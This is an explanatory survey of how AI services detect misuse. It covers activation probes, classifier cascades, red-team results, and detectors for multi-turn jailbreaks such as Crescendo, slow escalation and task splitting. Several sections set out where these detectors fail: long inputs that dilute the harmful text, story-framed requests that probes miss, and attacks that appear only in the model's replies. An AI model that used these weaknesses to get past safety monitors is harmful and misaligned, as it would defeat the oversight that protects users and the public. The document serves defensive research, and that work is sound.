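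Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives another reason for using probes, arguing that an attacker can trick a model into writing something harmful but will find it much harder to manipulate the model's internal activations. The evidence from other models is mixed. Kramár and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite requests for help with cyberattacks as parts of stories, and kept the ones that still drew harmful answers from the target model. Their selected probe missed 42% of these, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as a prompted judge, missed 21%. On requests altered with known jailbreak methods, the probe missed 2.4% and the judge missed 8.7%.

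### Sending only suspicious traffic to a larger classifier

A cascade runs a cheap check on all traffic and passes only suspicious cases to a costlier one. If the cheap check costs c₁ per exchange, the costlier one c₂, and the first passes on a share r of the traffic, the average cost is:

cost = c₁ + r × c₂

Anthropic's first cascade used two separate classifiers. The first checked all traffic and passed about 10% of it to the second, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5. The first cost about a third as much as the second, so the average cost was 0.33 + 0.10 × 1, or 0.43 times the cost of the second. The first stage accounted for about 77% of that average, so making it cheaper was the best way to save more.

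The final system uses a probe as the first stage, which brings c₁ almost to zero. In a test on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the next stage. Average compute was therefore about 0.055, roughly an eighth of what it had been. Cunningham and colleagues report the same eightfold reduction, and a total reduction of about 40-fold compared with running the original exchange classifier on everything. Some of the total reduction came from newer classifiers and more efficient software. In the first cascade, updating the larger classifier had by itself cut compute to a third.

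Anthropic estimates that the system would add roughly 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4. The percentage would be higher for a smaller model, because the larger classifier would need the same amount of computing while the model would need less to answer.

When the probe passes an exchange to the larger classifier, the system doesn't discard the probe's opinion. It combines the two logits:

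final logit = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

Suppose the probe gives an exchange a logit of 2, or a score of 0.88, and the classifier gives it a logit of −3. The final logit is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25, or a score of 0.44. If the service blocked exchanges at a score of 0.5 or higher, the user would get an answer, although the probe alone would have blocked the exchange.

Out of 100,000 exchanges, the probe would pass about 5,500 to the larger classifier, and the system would flag about 50. Fewer than one in a hundred of the exchanges passed on would end in a refusal. The first stage can therefore use a low threshold, because a false alarm there uses some extra computing but the user usually never learns of it.

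The second stage can't catch attacks that the probe misses. If the probe sent 90% of attacks to the larger classifier, the whole system could catch at most 90%, however good that classifier was. For the earlier cascade, the team therefore set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks from its own tests.

OpenAI divided the work differently. According to Cunningham and colleagues, its 2025 systems for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 began with a fast classifier that checked whether a conversation was about a topic such as biology. A second classifier, which needed more compute, then examined the conversations on that topic. Such a system would send all harmless biology questions to the second classifier, whereas Anthropic's probe should let most of them through.

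Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds with their probe. The system accepts requests with low scores, blocks those with high scores, and sends the rest to a language model. Sending about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash produced fewer errors than using either the probe or Flash alone, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped. This avoids running the language model on obvious attacks, but the probe's confident mistakes are never reviewed. Anthropic's system sends all high-scoring requests to the larger classifier, so a harmless request may still get an answer even if the probe gives it a very high score.

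### Results against attackers

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. None of their attacks got answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | Computing, relative to separate classifiers | Serious vulnerabilities found | Production traffic refused or flagged |
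|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The last three systems all judge replies in context. Together they had 8 serious vulnerabilities in about 993,000 attempts, or 0.8 per 100,000, compared with 1.9 per 100,000 for the separate classifiers. This is better evidence for exchange classifiers than the first comparison was. There is little basis for ranking the last three systems, because one more vulnerability would have doubled the final system's rate.

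Anthropic also changed the tests for the two cascades. It replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers sample questions with marking guides, and paid more for attacks that worked on many questions. Better information and stronger incentives should help testers find more vulnerabilities, which may have made the cascades look worse than they were, though the new questions could have had the opposite effect.

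The number of attempts is also a poor measure of effort. In the final test, testers made an attempt about every 32 seconds on average, so many were probably small variations or automated. A tester who sends a thousand versions of a failed attack lowers the reported rate without learning much about the system.

The bounty testers found no jailbreak for the cascade of two classifiers that drew answers to all eight questions with detail similar to an unprotected model's. Specialists outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for it, with a lot of effort and the help of automated tools. The testers also found no universal jailbreak for the final system, which is encouraging, but a better-equipped attacker may still find one, as the specialists did for the cascade.

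### Why the refusal rates aren't comparable

Anthropic says the final system's refusal rate is 87% lower than that of its first classifiers, based on a comparison of 0.05% with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper. The 0.38% was an increase over the refusals of a model without classifiers, while the 0.05% is the share of all queries that the final system flagged between December 1, 2025 and January 1, 2026.

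The 0.073% in the table is the refusal rate for Anthropic's later reconstruction of the older design, with separate input and output classifiers, during its first week in use. The final system's rate is about a third lower than that, but higher than the rates for the exchange classifier and the first cascade, so some of the reduction in computing may have led to more refusals. The systems ran at different times and on different traffic, which could also explain some of the differences.

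Anthropic's announcement describes the 0.05%, or about one query in 2,000, as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper's figure includes every flagged query, and some of these may have been real attacks. The false refusal rate per request could therefore be well below 0.05%. Someone would have to read the flagged queries to find out.

### What happens before the first word

An exchange classifier can stop an attack by scoring the request before the model writes anything, but Anthropic's final system works mainly during the reply. Cunningham and colleagues describe the probe as monitoring exchanges while the model writes, with the larger classifier running only if the probe's score crosses a threshold. In their tests on recorded attacks, they counted an attack as stopped if the alarm came at any point in the reply, so the results don't measure how many attacks the system would catch before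 the reply starts.

Probes can check a request before the model replies, because the model processes the whole request, producing the activations that probes use, before it writes its first word. The probes in *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a study of classifiers for malicious prompts, use the activations at the last token of the user's message. Kramár and colleagues also studied probes that judge only the input, and Google used their findings to deploy probes against cyber misuse in Gemini. An input-only probe catches an attack early but can't use evidence from the reply.

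Alfano and colleagues' probe scores both the request and the reply. It uses a small network that updates a summary of the conversation at each token, rather than a simple running average. The team replayed attacks that had succeeded against Beam and checked whether the probe would have flagged them. The estimated attack success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%, and most of the alarms came before the answer began. They set the threshold to flag 5% of the benign conversations in their validation data, which they describe as challenging. The same threshold flagged 0.56% of a separate set of ordinary coding sessions.

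The probe still missed at least one successful attack for 16 of the 88 harmful tasks in that test. The attacker also received no feedback from the probe. Someone who could see which attempts it blocked might find more ways past it.

The team also compared the probe with Kimi K3, a general language model prompted to judge the same text. On long conversations in which a model used tools, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages and Kimi K3 caught 72.7%. The probe also flagged more benign passages, 10.8% compared with Kimi K3's 7.2%. On single cybersecurity requests, the probe caught 78.7% of harmful ones and Kimi K3 caught 75.5%, but the probe flagged almost twice as many benign requests. Specialised training seems to have helped the probe most on the kind of conversation it was trained on.

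A probe needs very little arithmetic, but it can still slow a service down. Alfano and colleagues ran Beam on four graphics processors for 64 simultaneous users and held back each token until its score arrived. When the probe shared a processor with the model, the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds, an increase a user would hardly notice, and the service produced 4.8% less text. Giving the probe a fifth processor cut that loss of text to 0.6%, but the operator had to pay for the processor.

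Checks can also run after the model answers and reuse its work. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), Claude assesses each conversation just after replying, which is too late to withhold that reply.

### Long inputs and gaps in coverage

A probe that works well on short requests can fail on long ones. Kramár and colleagues trained linear probes on short text and tested them on harmful requests buried in large amounts of code. A probe that averaged its scores over the whole input missed 99% of the attacks, because the harmless code outweighed the few harmful tokens.

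A probe that takes the highest point of a running average solved that problem, missing only 1.7% of the long attacks, but it flagged 13.6% of long benign inputs because a longer text gives more chances for a high score. The probe the team selected learns which tokens matter, averages over short windows and takes the highest result. It missed 3.0% of the attacks and flagged 1.2% of the benign inputs. Training a different probe directly on long inputs gave similar accuracy but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

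Anthropic's probe also uses a running average, but it was trained differently, so these results don't show how it would perform. Cunningham and colleagues cut exchanges to at most 20,000 tokens when they analyzed the probe. The average input was about that long in the sample of Claude.ai traffic that Anthropic used in 2025 to estimate costs, so many real inputs are probably longer than any in the analysis.

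Kramár and colleagues report that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. An operator can retrain a probe on new attacks fairly cheaply, but each probe works only with the model whose activations it was trained on, so a new version of the model needs a new probe. A company that rents a model may not have access to the activations a probe needs.

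Checking every request also requires the checks to be running on all of them. Cunningham and colleagues found during development that software bugs could be as effective as a jailbreak, and they recommend testing the complete system as well as its classifiers. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers didn't cover its contractors' exchanges with its models for 11 months, a much larger gap that the company disclosed in a risk report.

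## How can a detector see manipulation spread over several messages?

When manipulation is gradual, some of the evidence is in how the messages relate to one another. A detector may have to detect that a user's fifth question returns to something the model refused to discuss when asked the second. Ordinary conversations also become more specific and return to earlier points, so the detector has to identify manipulation without stopping everyone who asks follow-up questions.

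### What gradual manipulation looks like

Hu, Salih and colleagues sorted 48,339 attack conversations by strategy to train a detector (*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, 2026). The group sizes depend on which collections the team used and what it generated, so they don't show how often real attackers use each strategy.

In about half of the conversations, the user makes the request seem legitimate with a story, such as claiming to be a journalist or researcher, or setting the request in a novel or historical study. Each message may be reasonable given the story, so a detector has to consider where the questions are heading and whether the story still explains them.

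In slow escalation, a conversation moves from a harmless subject towards a harmful one over 6 to 34 messages, counting the model's replies. There may be no clear turning point. Shorter versions start closer to the harmful subject, and each request goes a little further than the one before.

Some users respond to a refusal by repeating the request with a new justification, such as an emotional appeal, until the model complies. A detector that reads the model's replies can find the refusal and compare the requests before and after it. But people also rephrase harmless requests that a model has wrongly refused, so repetition is weak evidence by itself.

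An attacker can also split a task into parts and ask about each one separately. None of the questions looks dangerous, and they needn't become more extreme over the conversation. The detector has to work out what the combined answers would let the attacker do, which may require knowledge of the subject.

In some attacks, a single hostile message appears late in an otherwise harmless conversation, and the earlier messages are mostly a distraction. In others, the final message asks the model to rewrite a harmless discussion as something harmful, and that request may mean little without the discussion. A detector that reads one message at a time could do well on the first kind of attack but badly on the second.

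Harmless conversations can follow a similar course. A nursing student might start by asking how the liver works and end by asking what dose of paracetamol damages it. Hu and colleagues' training data therefore included hard negatives, which are harmless conversations that resemble attacks in form or subject.

### From Crescendo to current models

Crescendo, which Russinovich, Salem and Eldan described in 2024, is a well-known example of slow escalation. It leads the model through a series of harmless requests and reaches the harmful content only after building enough shared context.

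Another common test for detectors is MHJ (multi-turn human jailbreaks), a 2024 dataset of 537 conversations written by people. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) list 156 conversations that obscure the request, 146 that make it directly and 109 that hide the intention behind it. A detector could therefore do fairly well on MHJ without being good at recognising slow escalation.

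Multi-turn attacks still work on many newer models. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 closed models for the networking company Cisco, using 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 multi-turn attacks. Against Claude Opus 4.5, 2.2% of the single prompts and 11.2% of the multi-turn attacks succeeded. The rates were 2.7% and 24.7% for GPT-5.4, and 18.1% and 73.4% for Gemini 3 Pro. Against three Amazon models, the multi-turn attacks succeeded less often than the single prompts. The two tests used different attack techniques, so the number of turns may not explain the whole difference. Cisco, which sells AI security products, also tested the models without the filters that a commercial service might add.

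An earlier Cisco study, *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), tested multi-turn attacks on eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The attacks succeeded between 26% and 93% of the time, according to Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco*.

There is less evidence about multi-turn attacks on newer models. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1 did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn tests. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but many for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse, whether or not it needed several turns.

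Automated attackers can also keep revising a prompt until it works. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), the most successful method of this kind worked for 5.0% of harmful aims on Fable 5 and 8.8% on Fable 5.1. An attacker can make each attempt in a new conversation, so a detector that checks one conversation at a time may never detect the series.

Some jailbreaks that succeed in multi-turn tests don't need several turns. *ADVERSA* (2026) recorded 15 conversations with three models, and four ended in a jailbreak. Three of those jailbreaks succeeded on the first message. In the fourth conversation, the attacker changed approach after a refusal and then succeeded.

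Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, studied much longer conversations. They tested three open-weight models, with a second copy of each model playing a user who kept pursuing a harmful aim. At the first reply, 85% to 100% of responses were safe, depending on the model and the aim. The range was 38–61% at the sixth reply and 15–44% at the 51st. These figures come from only two harmful requests and one automated judge. They also include replies written after the model had already given in, so they don't measure how many conversations stayed safe throughout.

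The judge generally labelled more of the simulated user's messages safe as the conversations went on, even as the replies became less safe. A detector that read only the user's messages would have found less evidence late in the conversation, when the replies were least safe.

### Why adding the history may not help

An obvious solution is to give a guard model the whole conversation. In their Conf-Guard experiments, Zhang and colleagues tried this with the 1-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama Guard 3. They ran it before the AI system answered and set the threshold to stop 5% of benign conversations. They counted an attack as missed if its first malicious message got through.

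On one set of 208 synthetic attacks, Llama Guard missed 59.1% without the conversation history and 86.5% with it, a difference of 57 attacks. It also did worse with the history on the other three synthetic sets. On 86 human-written attacks from MHJ, it missed 79.1% without the history and 76.7% with it, a difference of only two attacks.

This measure gives no credit for recognising an attack one message later, which may put detectors that rely on accumulating evidence at a disadvantage. The synthetic attacks may also be unusually easy to spot from a single message. WildGuard, another guard model, read only the newest message and missed 12.0% of the attacks in the same synthetic set, compared with 69.8% of the human ones.

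Including earlier messages can make detection worse, perhaps partly because harmless text dilutes the evidence. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, hid short harmful passages in ordinary text from Wikipedia and tested 15 guard models, counting a model's strict and loose settings as separate models. As the total length grew from 256 to about 32,000 words, the average share of harmful passages they caught fell from 76% to 25%. For the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3, the share fell from 66% to 38% by about 1,000 words, which is not especially long for a conversation.

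The team then filled the same space with copies of the harmful passage. Detection fell only from 85% to 68%, so most of the original drop came from the harmless text rather than the length. The guard models' attention to the harmful passage also decreased as the text around it grew. In a test of six models, keeping only the harmful passage raised the average detection rate from 47.8% to 70.2%.

Dividing a long input into pieces and checking each one reduces dilution, and Chen and colleagues report that this improved the six models' average performance by 22%. But the earlier turns of an attack, unlike unrelated Wikipedia text, may contain evidence of what the user wants. If an attacker has split a task into parts, a detector that checks each piece separately could miss the connection between them.

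### Looking for an attack in the model's gradients

Sheta and colleagues found a similar problem with a very different kind of detector. GradSafe, an existing method for single prompts, uses gradients, which are lists of numbers that describe how small changes to a model's parameters would affect its error on a piece of text.

GradSafe puts the word "Sure" after a request, as though the model were about to comply. It then calculates the gradient of the model's error in predicting that reply. Unsafe requests tend to produce gradients that point in a similar direction, at least for certain parameters related to safety. GradSafe averages the gradients from known unsafe requests to get a reference, and measures how closely a new request matches it:

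score = (g · r) / (‖g‖ × ‖r‖)

Here g is the new gradient and r is the reference. The score is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The method can run before the model answers, but it needs access to the model's parameters.

To apply GradSafe to a conversation, Sheta and colleagues scored groups of consecutive user messages and kept the highest score. With a window of three, for example, they scored each message together with the two before it. They also tried scoring all the user's messages at once. They left out the model's replies.

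The attacks were the 537 MHJ conversations. The main benign set was 2,000 conversations from WildChat, the public collection of chatbot conversations, chosen to match the attacks in length. A smaller benign set had 183 conversations written by Gemini 2.5 Pro on subjects such as cooking and travel. The main tests used gradients from Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta.

With a window of three messages, the detector had an AUC of 0.98 against synthetic benign conversations, meaning it almost always scored the attacks higher. The AUC fell to 0.76 against real conversations from WildChat. A threshold that stopped 8.7% of the synthetic benign conversations stopped 90.9% of the WildChat ones.

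Most of the synthetic conversations were only two turns long, which also made them easier to separate from the attacks. Some of the WildChat conversations contained real jailbreak attempts, so a few of the false alarms may have been correct detections. Even so, an operator who relied on the synthetic test would have chosen a threshold that blocked almost everyone.

Reading more messages together generally made the detector worse on Llama:

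| User messages scored together | AUC on MHJ, using Llama | AUC on successful Crescendo attacks, using Llama | AUC on MHJ, using Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| 7 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| All | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.59 |

All these results use WildChat conversations for comparison. With the threshold set to stop 10% of them, scoring one message at a time caught 50.8% of the MHJ attacks, and scoring all the messages together caught 32.0%. Scoring single messages also worked better on conversations with seven or more user messages.

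The detector failed on Crescendo. Sheta and colleagues ran an automated version against Llama with 200 harmful aims and tested the detector on the 149 attacks that succeeded. Most of the AUCs were below 0.50, the level expected from guessing, which means the detector usually rated the attacks as safer than ordinary conversations. The user messages in the attacks were neutral and formal, and the harmful content generally appeared only in the model's replies, which the detector didn't read.

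On Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the full history worked best, although no setting was much better than guessing. The best window therefore depends on the model. Dilution may explain the results on Llama, but not those on Qwen. Neither subtracting the effect of the surrounding context nor building the reference from multi-turn attacks improved the results.

### A detector that compares summaries of messages

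Hu and colleagues designed a detector with two parts. One reads each message in a conversation separately, and the other compares the results.

Both parts use attention, the operation that lets a language model relate different parts of a text. Attention gives each item a match score against the others, turns those scores into weights with the softmax function, and takes a weighted average:

output = Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ

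Here vᵢ is the information from item i and wᵢ is its weight, which is larger for closer matches.

Attention takes a lot of computation on long texts because it compares every token with every other. The detector accepts up to 24 messages, including the model's replies, with up to 256 tokens in each. Joining 24 full-length messages would produce 6,144 tokens and require about 37.7 million comparisons per layer, while reading them separately requires about 1.6 million.

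The first part is a text model with 278 million parameters that reads one message at a time, with a marker showing whether the user or the AI system wrote it. It produces a list of 768 numbers that summarises the message, and another 768 numbers for each token. No information passes between messages at this stage, so two identical user messages get the same summary wherever they appear.

The second part compares the message summaries, which it receives in order along with each message's position and speaker. It uses attention across the summaries to relate messages that are far apart, such as an early refusal and a later request for the same thing. An extra slot collects information about the whole conversation.

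A summary can lose an important detail, such as the name of a chemical in a long question, so each layer also uses attention to draw information from the individual tokens. With 24 summaries and the extra slot, this takes at most about 154,000 comparisons, because the tokens aren't compared with one another again.

The best version repeats these two steps in four layers. It then takes a weighted average of the results for the messages, adds this to the extra slot, and calculates one logit for "safe" and another for "jailbreak". Softmax turns the two logits into probabilities. If the safe logit is 1 and the jailbreak logit is 3, the probability of a jailbreak is e³ / (e¹ + e³), or about 0.88.

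The team trained the detector on 98,626 conversations, 49% of them attacks. They first trained only the part that compares messages, then trained it together with the part that summarizes each message, so the summaries became more useful for the comparison.

### How well it worked

The test set had 14,038 conversations, of which 5,856 were attacks. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector caught 92.1% of the attacks, missing about 465, and wrongly flagged 2.8% of the benign conversations, or about 230.

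Claude Opus 4.7, a general-purpose model used as a judge, caught 78.3% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 5.8% of the benign conversations. A judge based on Llama 3.3 70B, which read at most the last four messages, caught 36.2% and wrongly flagged 3.4%.

The team also removed parts of the detector to see what each contributed:

| Version of the detector | Attacks caught | Benign conversations flagged |
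|---|---|---|
| Complete | 92.1% | 2.8% |
| Compares summaries but doesn't look again at the words | 90.8% | 5.1% |
| Looks again at the words but doesn't compare summaries | 78.3% | 3.0% |
| Takes a plain average of the summaries | 75.6% | 4.6% |

Comparing the summaries helped the detector catch many more attacks. The second look at the words mainly reduced false alarms. This makes sense if harmless tutorials and escalating attacks have a similar overall shape but differ in what the user asks for.

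The plain average (mean pooling) gives every message equal weight and ignores their order. It still caught almost as many attacks as Claude Opus 4.7, with fewer false alarms, so many of the attacks must be recognisable without following how the conversation develops. This result also suggests that much of the detector's advantage over Claude may come from training on similar conversations rather than from its design.

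Hu and colleagues also found that the detector attended mostly to early messages in benign conversations, but gave more weight to later messages in attacks, especially those from the user. They interpret this as a sign that the detector has learned to recognise escalation. But they didn't match the two groups by length, and if the attacks were longer on average, the detector would have had more late messages to attend to.

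### Does it catch the attack in time?

The detector doesn't use the final reply, so it can check the conversation before the model writes that reply. However, the test doesn't show that the detector would stop an attack before any harm appeared.

The training data labels a conversation as a jailbreak if the user manipulated the model into giving harmful content in any of its replies. Suppose the model gives harmful instructions in its third reply and the conversation continues to a sixth. The detector can read the third reply and still get full credit for flagging the conversation just before the sixth, although a live service would have needed the alarm before the third.

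The paper defines a measure of how early the detector raises an alarm, but reports no results for it. An operator using the detector live would have to run it before every reply. Each benign conversation would then have several chances to set off a false alarm, so the share of benign conversations stopped could be higher than 2.8%.

The detector can also miss the important part of a request because it keeps only 256 tokens of each message and only the 24 most recent messages. The test conversations averaged about 210 tokens per message, so many messages were probably over the 256-token limit.

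The data also make it hard to predict how the detector would perform elsewhere. The team generated 3,211 of the 5,856 test attacks (55%), including all the late hostile messages and most of the long escalations. It removed test conversations that shared an opening, an ending, or a first or last user message with a training conversation. This prevents direct copying between the training and test sets, but both still contain the same kinds of attack, and many of their benign conversations come from the same public collections.

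The comparison with Claude is uneven because Hu and colleagues trained their detector on nearly 100,000 labelled conversations, while Claude is a general model. They don't report the instructions they gave Claude, which can make a large difference to a judge's results. They also report Claude's detection and false alarm rates at only one setting, so it's unclear how many attacks it would catch at a false refusal rate of 2.8%. The researchers work for Zscaler, a security company, and chose both the test data and the comparison methods.

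The false alarm rate could also be much higher than the overall rate for people whose conversations resemble attacks. The benign test set included 1,246 generated conversations, most of them hard negatives (harmless conversations that resemble attacks) or discussions of security testing. If all of the roughly 230 false alarms came from these generated conversations, the detector would have stopped about 18% of them. The paper doesn't report false alarms by type of conversation, so the true rate for this group could be anywhere from zero to 18%.

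## How is a baseline of normal conversation built and used?

A detector trained on known attacks needs examples of them. Hu and colleagues had to generate some of their examples because existing collections contained too few attacks of certain kinds, and no collection includes attacks nobody has thought of yet. A service can instead describe ordinary use and measure how far each new conversation departs from it. Computer security researchers call this anomaly detection and have worked on it since the 1980s.

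*A Historical Perspective*, a textbook chapter, begins its account in 1980, when James P. Anderson wrote that audit records, the logs of what people do on a computer, could reveal misuse. In 1985 the US Navy funded the research institute SRI to build a prototype that combined statistics with fixed rules. Dorothy Denning then described the general method in *An Intrusion-Detection Model*, which she presented in 1986 and published in a journal in 1987.

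Denning's system keeps a profile of each user's past activity. It compares each new record with the profile, reports anything unusual, and updates the profile as habits change. If an accountant logs in every weekday at nine and opens the same few files, the system can report a 3 a.m. login that copies the whole payroll because it differs so much from the profile, even if nobody has seen that method of breaking in before. It will also report legitimate activity that is unusual, such as the accountant working through the night before a tax deadline.

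In *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls* (1998), Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji applied the idea to programs instead of people. A system call is a request that a program makes to the operating system, such as a request to open a file. They found that short sequences of these calls were good at separating normal from abnormal behaviour in several common programs. They recorded normal behaviour in two ways. One was to run a program through as many of its normal uses as possible, which covers functions that people seldom use but may not resemble real habits. The other was to record the program while real people used it, which is realistic but may include an intrusion that nobody noticed.

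Chatbot developers face the same choice, and it can determine whether a detector is usable. Sheta and colleagues set a threshold using synthetic conversations that would have stopped most real conversations. They recommend setting thresholds on realistic benign conversations and taking length into account.

Conversations are also harder to describe than programs. A program uses a limited set of system calls, so a detector can look for sequences that aren't on record. People rarely write the same message twice, so almost no new message would be on record. A detector for conversations needs a way to measure how similar two messages are, and the operator has to decide what to compare new messages with.

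### Normal compared with what?

A general chatbot can compare a new conversation with all its stored benign conversations. This may reveal messages that hardly anyone sends, such as a long passage in an improvised code. But the comparison will misjudge people whose jobs or interests are rare, and people who write in a language that rarely appears in the stored conversations. An attacker who asks an ordinary-sounding question will look normal.

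A narrower baseline covers one application. A question about resetting a router's password is unusual for a supermarket's recipe assistant but common for a general chatbot. On a service for hospital pharmacists, questions about fatal doses are routine, but a baseline of general conversation would flag many of them. The narrow baseline wrongly flags harmless uses that the application's designers didn't expect, such as a parent asking the recipe assistant for help with a child's fractions.

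*A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) describes a simple baseline for chatbots that look up documents before answering. When the operator launches the chatbot, the system stores a reference reply written in the intended style and role. It then measures how far each live reply is from the reference. If the distance is large, the system sends the reply for further review instead of blocking it, because good replies also vary. The check needs the finished reply, so it can't prevent the model from writing that reply, but it can inform a decision about the next message.

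The service can also compare a conversation with its own opening. This reveals a change of direction, and it requires no stored messages from other users. It misjudges people who simply change the subject, as most people do in a long conversation. It also gives the attacker control of the comparison. Someone who opens with a question about industrial chemistry has less distance to travel than someone who opens with a question about cakes. (Comparing a conversation with the same account's earlier ones is possible too, but requires the service to link and keep them.)

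### What a detector can measure

Several features of a conversation can serve as measurements, and each has an innocent explanation.

| Measurement | What might reveal an attack | Who else would produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A message unlike the benign ones on file | Someone with a rare job or hobby |
| Distance between successive messages | A hostile request after a long harmless discussion | Someone who changes the subject |
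| Direction of travel | Steady movement towards a dangerous subject | A student moving from basic to advanced questions |
| Specificity | A shift from general questions to quantities, materials and steps | Anyone following instructions |
| Rewording after a refusal | The same request with a new justification | Someone whose harmless request the model wrongly refused |

To tell whether a conversation is moving toward a dangerous subject, the detector needs to know which subjects are dangerous, in addition to having a record of benign conversations. It must also read the model's replies to recognise when a user rewords a request the model has refused.

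What a detector measures determines which attacks it can find. Suppose messages lie on a line, with cake recipes at 0 and explosives at 10. A patient attacker moves from 0 to 10 in steps of 1. A parent asks three questions about cakes and then one about a model volcano for school, which lies at 7. A detector that measures the distance between successive messages records at most 1 for the attacker but 7 for the parent. Measuring the distance from the first message would eventually catch the attacker, but a threshold below 7 would also flag the parent.

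A detector can also take these measurements inside the protected model. *NeuroFilter* (2026), a safeguard for agents that handle private information, uses "activation velocity", the change in the model's activations from one turn to the next:

vₜ = (aₜ − aₜ₋₁) / Δt

Here aₜ is the list of activations after the model has processed all the prompts up to turn t, and Δt is the interval between turns. NeuroFilter uses this signal to extend its single-turn probes to whole conversations. Because the activations depend on the earlier prompts, the message "And after that?" can produce a different change in a conversation about soup than in one about poison. Like any probe, the method needs access to the model's activations.

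The change in a conversation can come from a tool instead of the user. *Quantifying Conversation Drift in MCP via Latent Polytope* (2025) studies agents that get tools through MCP, a standard way of connecting models to outside services. In its experiments, malicious services put hostile instructions in a tool's description or in content the agent retrieves. A baseline of user messages would miss these attacks because the user's messages may be normal.

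### Measuring distance from benign messages

Most measures of similarity between messages start with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text. A language model trained for the purpose produces the list, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. "How do I roast potatoes?" should therefore land closer to "What's the best way to bake a potato?" than to a question about mortgages, even though the two potato questions share few words. If a and b are two embeddings, the ordinary straight-line distance between them is:

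‖a − b‖ = √((a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + … )

Conf-Guard, the system by Zhang and colleagues, uses this distance as a measure of how unusual a message is. It finds the k benign messages on file that lie closest to the new one and averages their distances:

outlier score = (1/k) · Σ ‖new message − neighbour‖

The team set k to 5. Low scores mean danger in their system, so they negated the average. Without the minus sign, a higher score means a more unusual message.

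Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this invented example uses two. The file below holds six benign messages. The service receives two new messages, a question about roasting potatoes at (2, 2) and one about beekeeping at (8, 9).

| Benign message on file | Position | Distance from the potato question | Distance from the beekeeping question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roast chicken | (2, 3) | 1.0 | 8.5 |
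| Fried rice | (3, 2) | 1.0 | 8.6 |
| Onion soup | (2, 1) | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| Flatbread | (1, 2) | 1.0 | 9.9 |
| Sponge cake | (2, 4) | 2.0 | 7.8 |
| Moving a beehive | (10, 8) | 10.0 | 2.2 |

The five nearest neighbours of the potato question are the other cooking questions, so its score is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 2) / 5, or 1.2. The beekeeping question has one close neighbour and four distant ones, so its score is 7.4. With k set to 1, the scores would have been 1.0 and 2.2. Averaging over five neighbours stops a single odd message on file from making other odd messages look normal, but a harmless subject needs about five examples before it counts as ordinary.

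When the system decides before the model answers, the outlier score depends only on the newest user message. Conf-Guard therefore measures how far that message is from benign messages in general, and the score contains no information about whether the conversation has drifted. "Can you make that more detailed?" would probably score as ordinary whatever "that" refers to. Zhang and colleagues combine the score with guard models, some of which can read the history, before deciding whether to halt the conversation.

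The reference files were fairly small, with 332 to 832 benign conversations. For the synthetic tests, a language model wrote these by asking for information on one of ten topics, such as travel, health or sports. For the tests with human-written attacks, the benign conversations came from WildChat.

The team checked whether the results depended on which conversations were in the baseline file. They redrew the file ten times for one of the synthetic datasets, and the results barely changed. Replacing the embedding model didn't alter their conclusions either. However, each new file came from the same generated collection as the benign test conversations. The check therefore shows that a few hundred conversations gave a stable baseline for that collection, but it didn't test how the baseline would work for a different service or a year later.

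### The shape of a conversation

The embeddings of successive messages in a conversation trace a path. *PsychoPass* (Ozmen and Majumdar, 2026), a working paper from the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore, examines whether the shape of that path gives early warning of a jailbreak.

They ran 7,525 automated Crescendo attacks of at most eight turns each against four open-weight models, and an automated judge rated 69.6% of the attacks successful. They then represented every message both as an embedding with 4,096 numbers and as a list of word counts that gives more weight to words that few messages contain.

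Some of the measurements describe the path as a whole. If v₁ to v_N are the positions of the messages, then:

path length L = Σ ‖vᵢ₊₁ − vᵢ‖

displacement D = ‖v_N − v₁‖

directness ≈ D / L

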